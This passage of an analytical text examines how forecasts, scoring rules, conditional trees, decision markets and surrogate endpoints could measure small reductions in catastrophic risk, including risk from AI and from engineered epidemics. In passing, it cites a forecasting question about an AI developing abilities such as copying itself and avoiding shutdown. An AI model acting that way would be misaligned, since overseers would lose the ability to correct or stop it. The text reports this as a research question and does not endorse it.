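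Only the spread of the differences now matters. The number of people needed is about 7.85 × s² / d², where s is the standard deviation of the differences in log-odds. If s is 0.3, about 64 people are enough. A spread of 0.3 means about two thirds of the forecasters give answers between a cut of a third and an increase of a fifth. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With a spread of 1, the study would need about 700 people, still far fewer than the 11,200 needed with two separate groups.

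The paired design also has weaknesses. A forecaster who rounds to one significant figure will answer 0.3% both times, because 0.27% rounds to 0.3%. Asking directly for the percentage by which the intervention changes the risk may be better. People who see both questions can also guess what the researcher hopes to find. Suppose the intervention is useless, but forecasters lower their second answer by a twentieth on average out of courtesy. With a spread of 0.3, a study of about 270 people would usually show a statistically significant reduction. Using separate groups avoids this problem, since nobody sees both versions, but the funder again needs thousands of forecasters.

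A paired study measures what forecasters believe about the effect. With 64 forecasters and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.0375. This estimates how much their average would vary if the funder recruited other forecasters of the same kind, not how far it is from the truth. If they have all read the same over-optimistic report about the intervention, a larger sample will reduce the standard error but not the bias from the report.

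Pairing also leaves the starting risk uncertain. The forecaster who answers 3% and 2.7% gets the relative reduction in the running example right, but her absolute reduction of 0.3 percentage points is ten times the true figure. A funder who needs to estimate the number of lives saved still has to decide whose starting risk to use.

### Can track records show who is right?

The forecasters' track record so far does not favour either optimists or pessimists about long-term risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Every correlation between people's accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimates of the long-term risks was close to zero.

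On the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts shared a bias toward underestimating AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% likely. Because both groups erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the bias. Averaging did help across the resolved questions as a whole, and the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

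Thirty-eight questions are too few to test anyone's judgement of small probabilities. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no realistic number would be enough. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always states it. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

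These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions in the example, so most of the gap between their scores comes from luck in which events each happened to forecast. If they answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and their luck on those questions cancels exactly. A funder gains the same advantage by asking each person for both numbers.

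On shared questions, F's average advantage in the logarithmic score is about 0.000025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. F has a 95% chance of leading once the average advantage is 1.645 times its standard error, which is 0.005 divided by the square root of the number of questions. This requires about 108,000 questions with the logarithmic score and about 81,000 with the Brier score.

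Most of those questions are still wasted, because they don't help to distinguish F from G. If the organisers choose only questions with true probabilities below 1%, spread evenly over that range, about 1,100 are enough with the logarithmic score. A tournament of that size would be possible, though more than six times as large as the one in 2022. The organisers would have to find the questions without knowing the true probabilities, perhaps by using dam failures, plane crashes and other rare events with good statistics.

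A short record can be misleading even on well-chosen questions. On five such questions, F would beat G about 97% of the time, because none of the events would happen and F had given lower probabilities. A forecaster who gave every event a probability of zero would beat both. Scores start to favor accuracy over optimism only when the record is long enough to contain several of the rare events.

Competitors may already exploit this. Satopää and colleagues found that, in the last days before a question closed, superforecasters' probabilities were too low on average. They suspect some forecasters lowered their probabilities to try to win. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% will get a slightly better Brier score 95% of the time and a much worse one the other 5%.

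Even 1,100 questions would reveal only a large error, such as never forecasting below 1%. The running example requires distinguishing 0.3% from 0.27%. Suppose the true rate is 0.27%, and one forecaster always says 0.27% while another always says 0.3%. They would have to answer about 335,000 of the same questions for the first to have a 95% chance of a better score. Scoring forecasters has the same sample-size problem as counting catastrophes, except that the questions can come from many fields at once.

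Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at forecasting in one field may not carry over to another. Someone who forecasts elections well has not shown that she can forecast an alien landing, and they consider extinction by AI just as remote from anything on which forecasters have been tested. They contrast AI with asteroids, for which astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable model exists for AI, where the main uncertainties concern future technology and how people will govern it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI because of these probabilities. They also suspect that the probabilities are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on it or forecast it.

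Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy relies on some estimate, whether or not they state it. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, since people attach very different numbers to such words. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to increase the risk, and their critics want to know by how much. Defenders also argue that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of similar past events. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

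The reply is convincing about the value of stating a number, but less so as a defence of very small numbers. A forecast between 34% and 70% has plenty of room to move with the news, and the answer arrived within weeks, but nobody will get such an answer about extinction. The defenders suggest paying less attention to people whose short-range forecasts of AI keep failing. That seems reasonable for AI progress, but the near-zero correlations in the tournament don't support extending it to extinction risk.

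### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They propose adding other measures of good judgement. One is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers pay forecasters according to how well they predict one another's forecasts. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the answers are in, without waiting until 2100.

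The idea is that honest work should be the best strategy. If you know that the other forecasters are careful and will spend days on the question, the best way to predict their answer may be to work out the right answer yourself and assume they will get close to it. If they reason the same way, everyone has an incentive to research the question and report what they find. This assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other.

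Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that reciprocal scoring has produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring in some real settings, including predictions of the effects of Covid-19 policies. The Covid-19 case is encouraging because it concerned the effects of interventions. But those forecasters had data on the disease and on what similar measures had done, so effort could improve their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort can improve forecasts of extinction by AI, for which there is little evidence to find.

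In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This is evidence for the lower probabilities only if people who are better at predicting other people's views also understand the risks better, which the tournament could not test.

A prediction of what others will say is also easy to mistake for a probability. When the institute launched LEAP, it asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress as closest to reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that someone could be almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid-progress description, and the institute corrected the report.

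Published results weaken the method further because they make it easier for forecasters to predict each other's answers. Anyone asked to guess superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by AI can look up their 2022 median, 0.38%, and adjust it slightly. If the others do the same, they will all score well, whatever the actual risk is. Similarly, if an intervention's makers advertise that it cuts a risk by a tenth, that is the easiest figure for forecasters to agree on.

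## Conditional forecasts and the information in early indicators

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the answer, but forecasters can see within a few years whether some events that would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe have happened. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens, such as the chance of an epidemic in 2028 if an AI system passes a certain test by early 2026. If forecasters state in advance how much each early event would change their estimate of the risk, a funder can adjust the estimate as the events occur.

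### How the probabilities fit together

A researcher who wants a conditional forecast usually asks for three numbers. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe next year at 0.3%, gives some warning sign (the indicator) a 20% chance of occurring first, and thinks the risk would rise to 0.9% if it occurred. Her answers also determine the risk if the indicator does not occur. In 10,000 years like the next one, she would expect 30 catastrophes. The indicator would occur in 2,000 of those years, and 0.9% of them, or 18, would have a catastrophe. The other 12 catastrophes must fall in the 8,000 years without the indicator, so the risk in those years is 0.15%.

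The conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is, therefore average back to the unconditional one: 0.2 × 0.9% + 0.8 × 0.15% = 0.3%. If the average were higher, the forecaster would expect her estimate to rise, on average, after she looked for the indicator, so she should raise it now. The rule also limits how far the indicator can raise her estimate. If the indicator has a 20% chance of occurring, the limit is 1.5%, which would require all 30 catastrophes to fall in the 2,000 years with the indicator.

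The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one, but people easily break this rule. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight experienced forecasters how various events would change the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. At first, the forecasters often gave answers that made extinction together with the event more likely than extinction overall. The survey software checked for this contradiction and prompted them to revise their answers.

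### Value of information

An indicator is worth watching if it has a reasonable chance of occurring and would change the forecast a good deal. The value of information combines the two. It is how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecast of the outcome, weighted by how likely each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues measure the change by the expected gain in the logarithmic score. If the answer moves a forecaster from a probability q to a probability p, and p is right, the expected gain is

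p × ln(p/q) + (1−p) × ln((1−p)/(1−q))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the forecaster raises her forecast from 0.3% to 0.9% if the indicator occurs, a gain of about 0.0039, and lowers it to 0.15% if it does not, a gain of about 0.00046. The value of information is the weighted average, 0.2 × 0.0039 + 0.8 × 0.00046, or about 0.00115, and nearly a third of it comes from the years when the indicator does not occur.

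A value of 0.00115 means little by itself, partly because someone who starts out almost certain has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the most she could learn, which is what she would learn by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For a starting risk of 0.3%, this maximum is 0.003 × ln(1/0.003) + 0.997 × ln(1/0.997), or about 0.0204. The indicator provides 5.6% of this maximum.

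Very different indicators can have the same score. An event that has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would raise the risk forecast from 0.3% to 30% is also worth 5.6% of the maximum. A funder would find it much less useful to monitor, because it almost certainly won't happen and its absence would lower the forecast only to 0.27%.

### Interviewing experts to find better questions

Most people who write forecasting questions don't choose them for their value of information. McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee named an event that they considered at least 10% likely by about 2030 and that would greatly change their estimate of the chance of extinction by AI. Interviewees then assumed the event had happened and named a later one, usually continuing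 to about 2070. The researchers call the resulting diagram a conditional tree. They offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the events into 75 questions, most with precise rules for deciding the answer.

Eight superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.25% on average, first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions from the interviews. The researchers selected 13 of these and asked the forecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each, as well as on each of ten popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was whether, by 2050, AI systems will unintentionally kill more than a million people and a panel of experts will judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of something similar. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI will announce that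 it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

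When only seven or eight people answer a question, one person can account for much of the average score. The second-highest score, 3.55%, was for a question about AI systems locking large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections, the internet or housing by 2030. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but thought it would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Her answers scored 25% of the maximum. Without them, the question would have scored about 0.5%, and the average for the interview questions due by 2030 would have been about a third lower.

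Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the same forecaster's answers to the same question had been worth only 1.8% of the maximum. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's quick and later ratings was 0.03. Every forecaster who answered in the quick round rated a question about AI revenue zero, but it later ranked second among the 2030 questions. Some of this instability is to be expected from one-minute answers, and ratings of the later questions were steadier. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the main survey. The ranking is therefore too uncertain for a government to use in choosing which warning sign to monitor.

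The ninefold advantage may also be partly due to how the questions were selected. Two of the 13 interview questions were drawn at random from those that had scored poorly in screening, and they scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best platform questions. The advantage also reflects the views of people who all considered extinction by AI unlikely. In a survey of 11 worried experts, whose average estimate of that risk was about 17%, a popular Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.19%. Only two interview questions scored higher with that group, though just four to six experts answered each question.

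The value of information is also a poor guide to whether a safeguard is worth buying. Suppose a forecaster thinks the intervention in the running example is equally likely to work as intended, leaving a risk of 0.27%, or to do nothing, leaving 0.3%. Finding out whether it works would be worth about 0.02% of the maximum. The superforecasters gave the same score to a question on whether the organisers of RoboCup, a robot football competition, will announce by 2050 that robots have met its ultimate goal. A funder deciding whether to pay for the intervention would still badly want to know whether it works, even though the answer would hardly change the forecast.

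### What would change people's minds

An early indicator could also show whose estimate of the risk to trust. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such indicators in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued online and on video calls, and searched for "cruxes", early questions whose answers would change their minds the most.

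The median sceptic's forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%, though many people did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Inattention doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

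One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Either answer should bring the two sides closer together. A real demonstration would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments, and years of AI progress with no such finding would reassure the worried participants.

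The institute calculated that resolving one of its best cruxes would close the gap between the worried participants and the sceptics by an expected 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or only about 5%. Many of the other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The worried participants' best questions tended to concern progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, would move neither side much. Both sides would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

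Much of the disagreement concerns events long after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Events before 2030 will therefore probably not settle which group's starting risk a funder should use.

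### When the indicator arrives early

Conditional forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey, the source of the 0.3% in the running example, asked experts to reconsider that figure under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, an AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems with laboratory experiments. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic in that scenario at 1.5%, five times the baseline. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

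An expert who gave exactly these two answers would have to put the chance of the AI result at 20% or less, since 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits the participants' other answers, as most did not expect an AI to match the top team until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

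Taken at face value, the experts' conditional forecasts then imply a risk of about 1.5%. A safeguard that cut this risk by a tenth would lower it by 0.15 percentage points, five times the reduction in the running example. But the experts might not update as they had predicted. If an expert had assumed that only a far more capable AI could pass the test, she might decide after seeing o3 pass that the test was easier than she had thought and that passing it was weaker evidence of danger. Finding out how the experts' forecasts actually changed requires asking them again.

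The survey's experts also expected two safeguards to cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The safeguards were DNA screening in the major economies and a requirement that leading AI models be proprietary and protected against misuse. The fall of 0.85 percentage points is 28 times the effect in the running example. Because the estimate covers both safeguards together, a funder who can afford only one can't tell how much that one would reduce the risk.

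### Risk if a policy is adopted, and risk because it is adopted

Part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may be due to something other than the safeguards. A conditional forecast compares worlds that have the safeguards with worlds that don't, and these may differ in other ways. If all the major economies manage to pass screening laws, their governments are probably competent in other respects too, which would lower the risk further. The survey removed one large difference by specifying what AI could do in both cases, but others may remain.

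The bias can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the coming year will be alarming, with a 0.7% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it will be calm, with a 0.2% risk. The overall risk is 0.3%. A policy would cut the risk by a tenth in either kind of year, to 0.27% overall. But frightened governments are more likely to adopt it, so the chance of adoption is 80% in an alarming year and 20% in a calm one.

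If a forecaster hears only that governments have adopted the policy, she should think the year is equally likely to be alarming or calm. Her forecast should then be halfway between 0.63% and 0.18%, or about 0.41%. If she hears that they have not adopted it, the year is probably calm and her forecast should be 0.23%. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who took the difference between them as the effect of the policy would conclude that it raises the risk by about three quarters.

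A researcher can avoid this by asking for the risk if a coin toss decides whether governments adopt the policy. Adoption is then unrelated to the kind of year, and the forecaster should answer 0.27% with the policy and 0.3% without it. Telling her which kind of year to assume also works, since the policy cuts the risk by a tenth in both kinds. But the researcher may not think of every difference that matters, and people may find it hard to ignore what they would infer from a real decision.

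Early indicators raise the same problem. In the first example, an indicator had a 20% chance of occurring, and the risk was 0.9% if it occurred and 0.15% if it didn't. If an intervention cut the chance of the indicator from 20% to 16% and these two risks stayed the same, the overall risk would fall from 0.3% to 0.27%. Detecting the change in the indicator takes about 1,400 observations per group, compared with 496,000 for the change in the risk itself. But the two risks will stay the same only if the indicator helps to cause the catastrophe. If it is only a warning sign, an intervention could make it less common without reducing the overall risk.

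Some indicators of risk clearly don't cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would double their estimate of the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory work among people with access to AI. Such a result would reveal a danger that already existed, so cancelling the trial would not make anyone safer.

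### Does a warning shot raise or lower the risk?

A "warning shot", an early accident or abuse that shows how dangerous AI can be, may both indicate higher risk and prompt action that reduces it. In *Conditional Trees*, the worried experts considered extinction 1.9 times as likely as before, on average, if AI systems locked large numbers of people out of bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute published this result, a reader agreed that such an event would be a sign of more dangerous AI. But he argued that it could also frighten companies, governments and the public into acting, and he thought it far from obvious which effect was larger.

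The institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that those who did might not have expected this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. Its 2023 project had asked about escalating incidents that killed many people or did enormous damage. The worried participants in that project thought the risk would fall if such incidents occurred, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

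The two answers are compatible because a conditional forecast combines everything the event would reveal with everything it would cause. *Conditional Trees* did not restrict its forecasters to causal links or ask them which links they had in mind. The highest-scoring question, about AI killing a million people, leaves less room for the hopeful interpretation because it specifies that the response has failed.

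Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. One question asked whether the world would still have no aligned, highly general AI system by 2070. On average, a yes multiplied the worried experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 1.5 but lowered the superforecasters' estimates by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken a yes as a sign that nobody had built such an AI at all, aligned or not. Neither number measures how much successful alignment would change the risk.

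### Betting on the effect of a policy

Decision markets estimate conditional probabilities from the prices of traded contracts. A market sells two contracts that each pay $1 if the catastrophe happens, one for the case where governments adopt the policy and one for the case where they don't. Once governments decide, the market cancels all trades in the contract for the other case and refunds the money. The price of each contract should therefore settle near the probability of catastrophe in its case, and a decision-maker could choose the option with the lower price.

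In the example above with alarming and calm years, the contract for adoption would trade at about 0.41 cents and the contract for non-adoption at 0.23 cents. Someone who followed these prices would reject a policy that works, even though each price correctly reflects the years in which that contract would count.

The bias disappears if traders know as much as the decision-maker does. Once everyone can see that the year is alarming, the prices should be 0.63 cents with the policy and 0.7 cents without it, which favours the policy. But governments often act on secret information. They could promise to decide by lottery in, say, one case in ten, and the market could cancel all trades in the other nine. The prices would then reflect the effect of the policy, but governments would have to leave some decisions about catastrophic risks to chance.

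It would be hard to measure an effect as small as the one in the running example even with a well-designed market. Suppose the contract for adoption trades at 0.3 cents, and a trader knows that the true risk with the policy is 0.27%. She can expect to make $3 by selling 10,000 contracts. But she has to set aside nearly $10,000 to guarantee the payout, and at 4% interest that money could earn about $400 in a year. If only one case in ten counts, her expected profit falls to 30 cents. She has no reason to correct the price, so it could easily stay wrong by more than the policy's entire effect.

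## When an intermediate measure can stand in for the outcome

A fall in the frequency of a warning sign from 20% to 16% is far easier to detect than any resulting fall in catastrophic risk. For a similar reason, medical researchers measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, or tumour size instead of survival. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed tests for when such a surrogate endpoint can safely replace the outcome.

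Trials with surrogates are shorter, smaller and statistically more powerful, as DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020). The standard example of a successful surrogate is viral load in HIV, the amount of virus in the blood. HIV usually takes years to cause serious illness, so a trial that counted illnesses and deaths would need many patients and a long wait. Viral load can be measured in every participant, and *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* (2026) points out that a measure available for everyone gives a trial more power with fewer people.

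The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted more evidence than a link between high HIV viral load and illness. Its *Guidance for Industry* (2002) describes how scientists from companies, universities and government analysed trials with a total of more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell early in treatment had a lower risk of the disease getting worse. The scientists could do this analysis only because some patients in the trials had become sicker. *FDA Finalizes HIV Drug Development Guidance* (Mezher, 2015) reports that the FDA now grants full approval to HIV drugs based on such surrogate measures.

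### Does the surrogate capture the whole effect?

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. He wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the outcome too. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, summarise his criteria as three conditions: the treatment affects the surrogate, the surrogate affects the outcome, and the surrogate fully captures the treatment's effect on the outcome. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In a simplified form, it is

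P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. If we already know a patient's viral load, learning whether she took the drug should tell us nothing more about her prospects. The warning sign meets this condition if the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.9% when the sign occurs and 0.15% when it doesn't, both with the intervention and without it.

A study may find no remaining effect because the study is too small to detect one. Suppose a researcher wants to check that the intervention does not also cut the risk by a tenth, from 0.9% to 0.81%, in years when the warning sign occurs. Those years make up only 16% to 20% of the total, so she would need about 920,000 world-years in each group for 80% power. She could count catastrophes directly, without a surrogate, in little more than half as many world-years.

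*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses another weakness of Prentice's criteria, which is that they don't account for causes shared by the surrogate and the outcome. For example, an HIV drug might lower viral load in everyone except patients with a second, hidden illness. Among patients whose viral load stays high, everyone who took the drug would have the second illness, but many who didn't take it would not. The treated patients would die sooner, so the drug would look harmful at a given viral load even if it harmed nobody. A checklist for trial reports, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

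In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced Prentice's yes-or-no question with a percentage. The proportion of the treatment effect explained is

PE = 1 − βₛ / β

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If a drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points, but by only 2 points among patients with the same surrogate value, the surrogate explains 80% of the effect.

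Despite its name, this measure is not a true proportion, because it exceeds 100% whenever the adjustment reverses the direction of the effect. Its confidence interval is also very wide unless the treatment effect is more than four times its standard error, according to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. In a trial with the usual 80% power, the effect is 2.8 times its standard error, and raising that ratio to 4 takes about twice as many patients. In the running example, reaching 4 would take about a million world-years in each group. The measure is also unreliable for surrogates that follow the treatment closely. If every treated patient has a low viral load and every untreated patient a high one, there are no treated and untreated patients with the same load to compare.

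### What the surrogate would have been

Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different comparison in 2002, which they called principal stratification. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it. Treatment doesn't change which pair a patient has, so comparing treated and untreated patients with the same pair is fair in a way that comparing patients with the same observed value is not. S is a "principal surrogate" if, for every value s,

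P(T(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

where T(1) and T(0) are the outcomes with and without the treatment. In words, where the treatment would leave the surrogate unchanged, it also leaves the outcome unchanged. The equation covers only those patients. Frangakis and Rubin therefore also required the surrogate to predict the outcome well in a future study, as Weir and Taylor (2022) note in their review, *Informed decision‐making*.

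In the running example, suppose the intervention sometimes prevents the warning sign and never causes it. Out of 100 years, the sign would occur in 16 and not occur in 80, with or without the intervention. In the other four, the intervention prevents it. If the intervention lowers the risk in those four years from 0.9% to 0.15% and doesn't change it in the other 96, the overall risk falls by 4% of 0.75 percentage points, or 0.03 percentage points.

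A funder can't check this account directly. When the intervention is in place and the sign doesn't appear, nobody knows whether it would have appeared without the intervention, so the four years in which it would have can't be distinguished from the other 80. This is Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference again, applied to the surrogate. Researchers who use the method have to add assumptions about the values they can't see.

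### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues took a more practical route in 2000 by comparing trials instead of patients. In each trial i, random assignment allows an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and of its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. With enough trials, one can plot the second against the first and fit a line:

βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error

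R²(trial), the squared correlation between the two sets of effects, measures the trial-level association. It equals 1 if the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. R²(individual) measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients.

Buyse and colleagues applied this approach to 20 trials of treatments for colorectal cancer, with survival as the outcome. In early disease, where surgeons can remove the tumour, the surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. In advanced disease, it was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died. They measured effects with hazard ratios, which divide the rate of events under the new treatment by the rate under the standard one, so a ratio of 0.9 means a rate 10% lower.

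| | Early disease | Advanced disease |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10 | 10 |
| Patients | 10,255 | 3,089 |
| Correlation between patients' endpoints | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Correlation between treatment effects | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The last row shows the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on survival. To find it, Buyse and colleagues drew limits on either side of the fitted line, and 95% of future trials should fall between them. The threshold is where the less favourable limit reaches zero effect on survival. A new treatment for early disease therefore has to cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7% before we can confidently predict that it prolongs life. In advanced disease, the cut has to be at least 14%.

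These thresholds assume we know the effect on the surrogate exactly. In a real trial, the whole confidence interval has to lie beyond the threshold. A treatment for early disease with an estimated hazard ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.77 to 0.94 would not qualify.

For small effects, the threshold can be a bigger obstacle than sample size. A treatment that cut the rate of progression in advanced disease by 10% would fall short of the required 14%, no matter how many patients were in its trial. The remaining uncertainty is about how the surrogate relates to survival, and only trials that measure both can reduce it.

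The threshold for advanced disease also depends heavily on one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment had extremely large benefits on both endpoints. Without that trial, the correlation between treatment effects falls from 0.99 to 0.74 and the threshold moves from 0.86 to 0.77. Several drugs that regulators had recently approved had hazard ratios of around 0.8 for progression, which would meet the 0.86 threshold but not the 0.77 one. Buyse and colleagues checked the trial for faults, found none, and kept it in their analysis.

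They also tried a method that fits the line to whichever five of the ten trials lie closest to it. For a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 for progression, the ordinary line predicts a 14% lower death rate, and this one predicts 6%. The predicted benefit therefore differs by more than a factor of two depending on which method is applied to the same ten trials.

An earlier analysis of two interferon trials found almost no relationship between effects on progression and effects on survival. But interferon had no overall effect on either, so the surrogate had little to predict. Buyse and colleagues concluded that validating a surrogate requires treatments that work, preferably to different degrees.

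Noise can also create a relationship that isn't there. If the treated group happens to include more healthy people, both the surrogate and the outcome will look better, whatever the treatment does. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms that use short experiments to predict long-run effects. It describes a simple check that randomly reshuffles who counts as treated, so that every true effect is zero. Strong relationships between the estimated effects on different measures still appear. One remedy is to split each experiment in half and estimate the effect on the surrogate from one half and on the outcome from the other. Anyone validating a surrogate on interventions with small effects would need such a correction, because noise would account for most of the variation between trials.

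### Tumours that shrink and patients who live no longer

A surrogate can predict which patients will live longer without predicting which treatments will prolong life. Buyse and colleagues describe a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer than those whose tumours did not. The treatments had highly significant effects on tumour shrinkage, but those effects correlated very poorly with the treatments' effects on survival.

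A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all patients are robust and live 24 months, the other half are frail and live 12, and no drug changes how long either group lives. The standard drug shrinks tumours in 40% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones. Four out of five patients whose tumours shrink are therefore robust, so these responders live 21.6 months on average, compared with 16.8 for non-responders. A new drug doubles both response rates. Responders still live longer than non-responders, but the average patient lives 18 months on either drug.

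DeMets and colleagues cite similar results for checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. Across 24 trials, the correlation between effects on tumour response and effects on survival was only 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. For progression-free survival, one of the surrogates in the colorectal trials, it was 0.42. They suspect both measures miss these drugs' longer-term effects. A surrogate that works for one drug class may therefore fail for another, and they warn that it may even fail for a different drug in the same class.

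The same caution applies to tests of AI systems. If developers whose systems score better have fewer accidents, that may be because careful developers do well on both. An intervention that raises the scores may therefore not prevent accidents.

### Combining several early measures

One measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the early measures but ends too soon to observe the outcome. The other follows different people for long enough to record both, and need not record who received the treatment. The researcher uses the second set to estimate the surrogate index,

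μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average outcome Y among people with early measures s and background characteristics x. She then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. If treatment was random, the estimated effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

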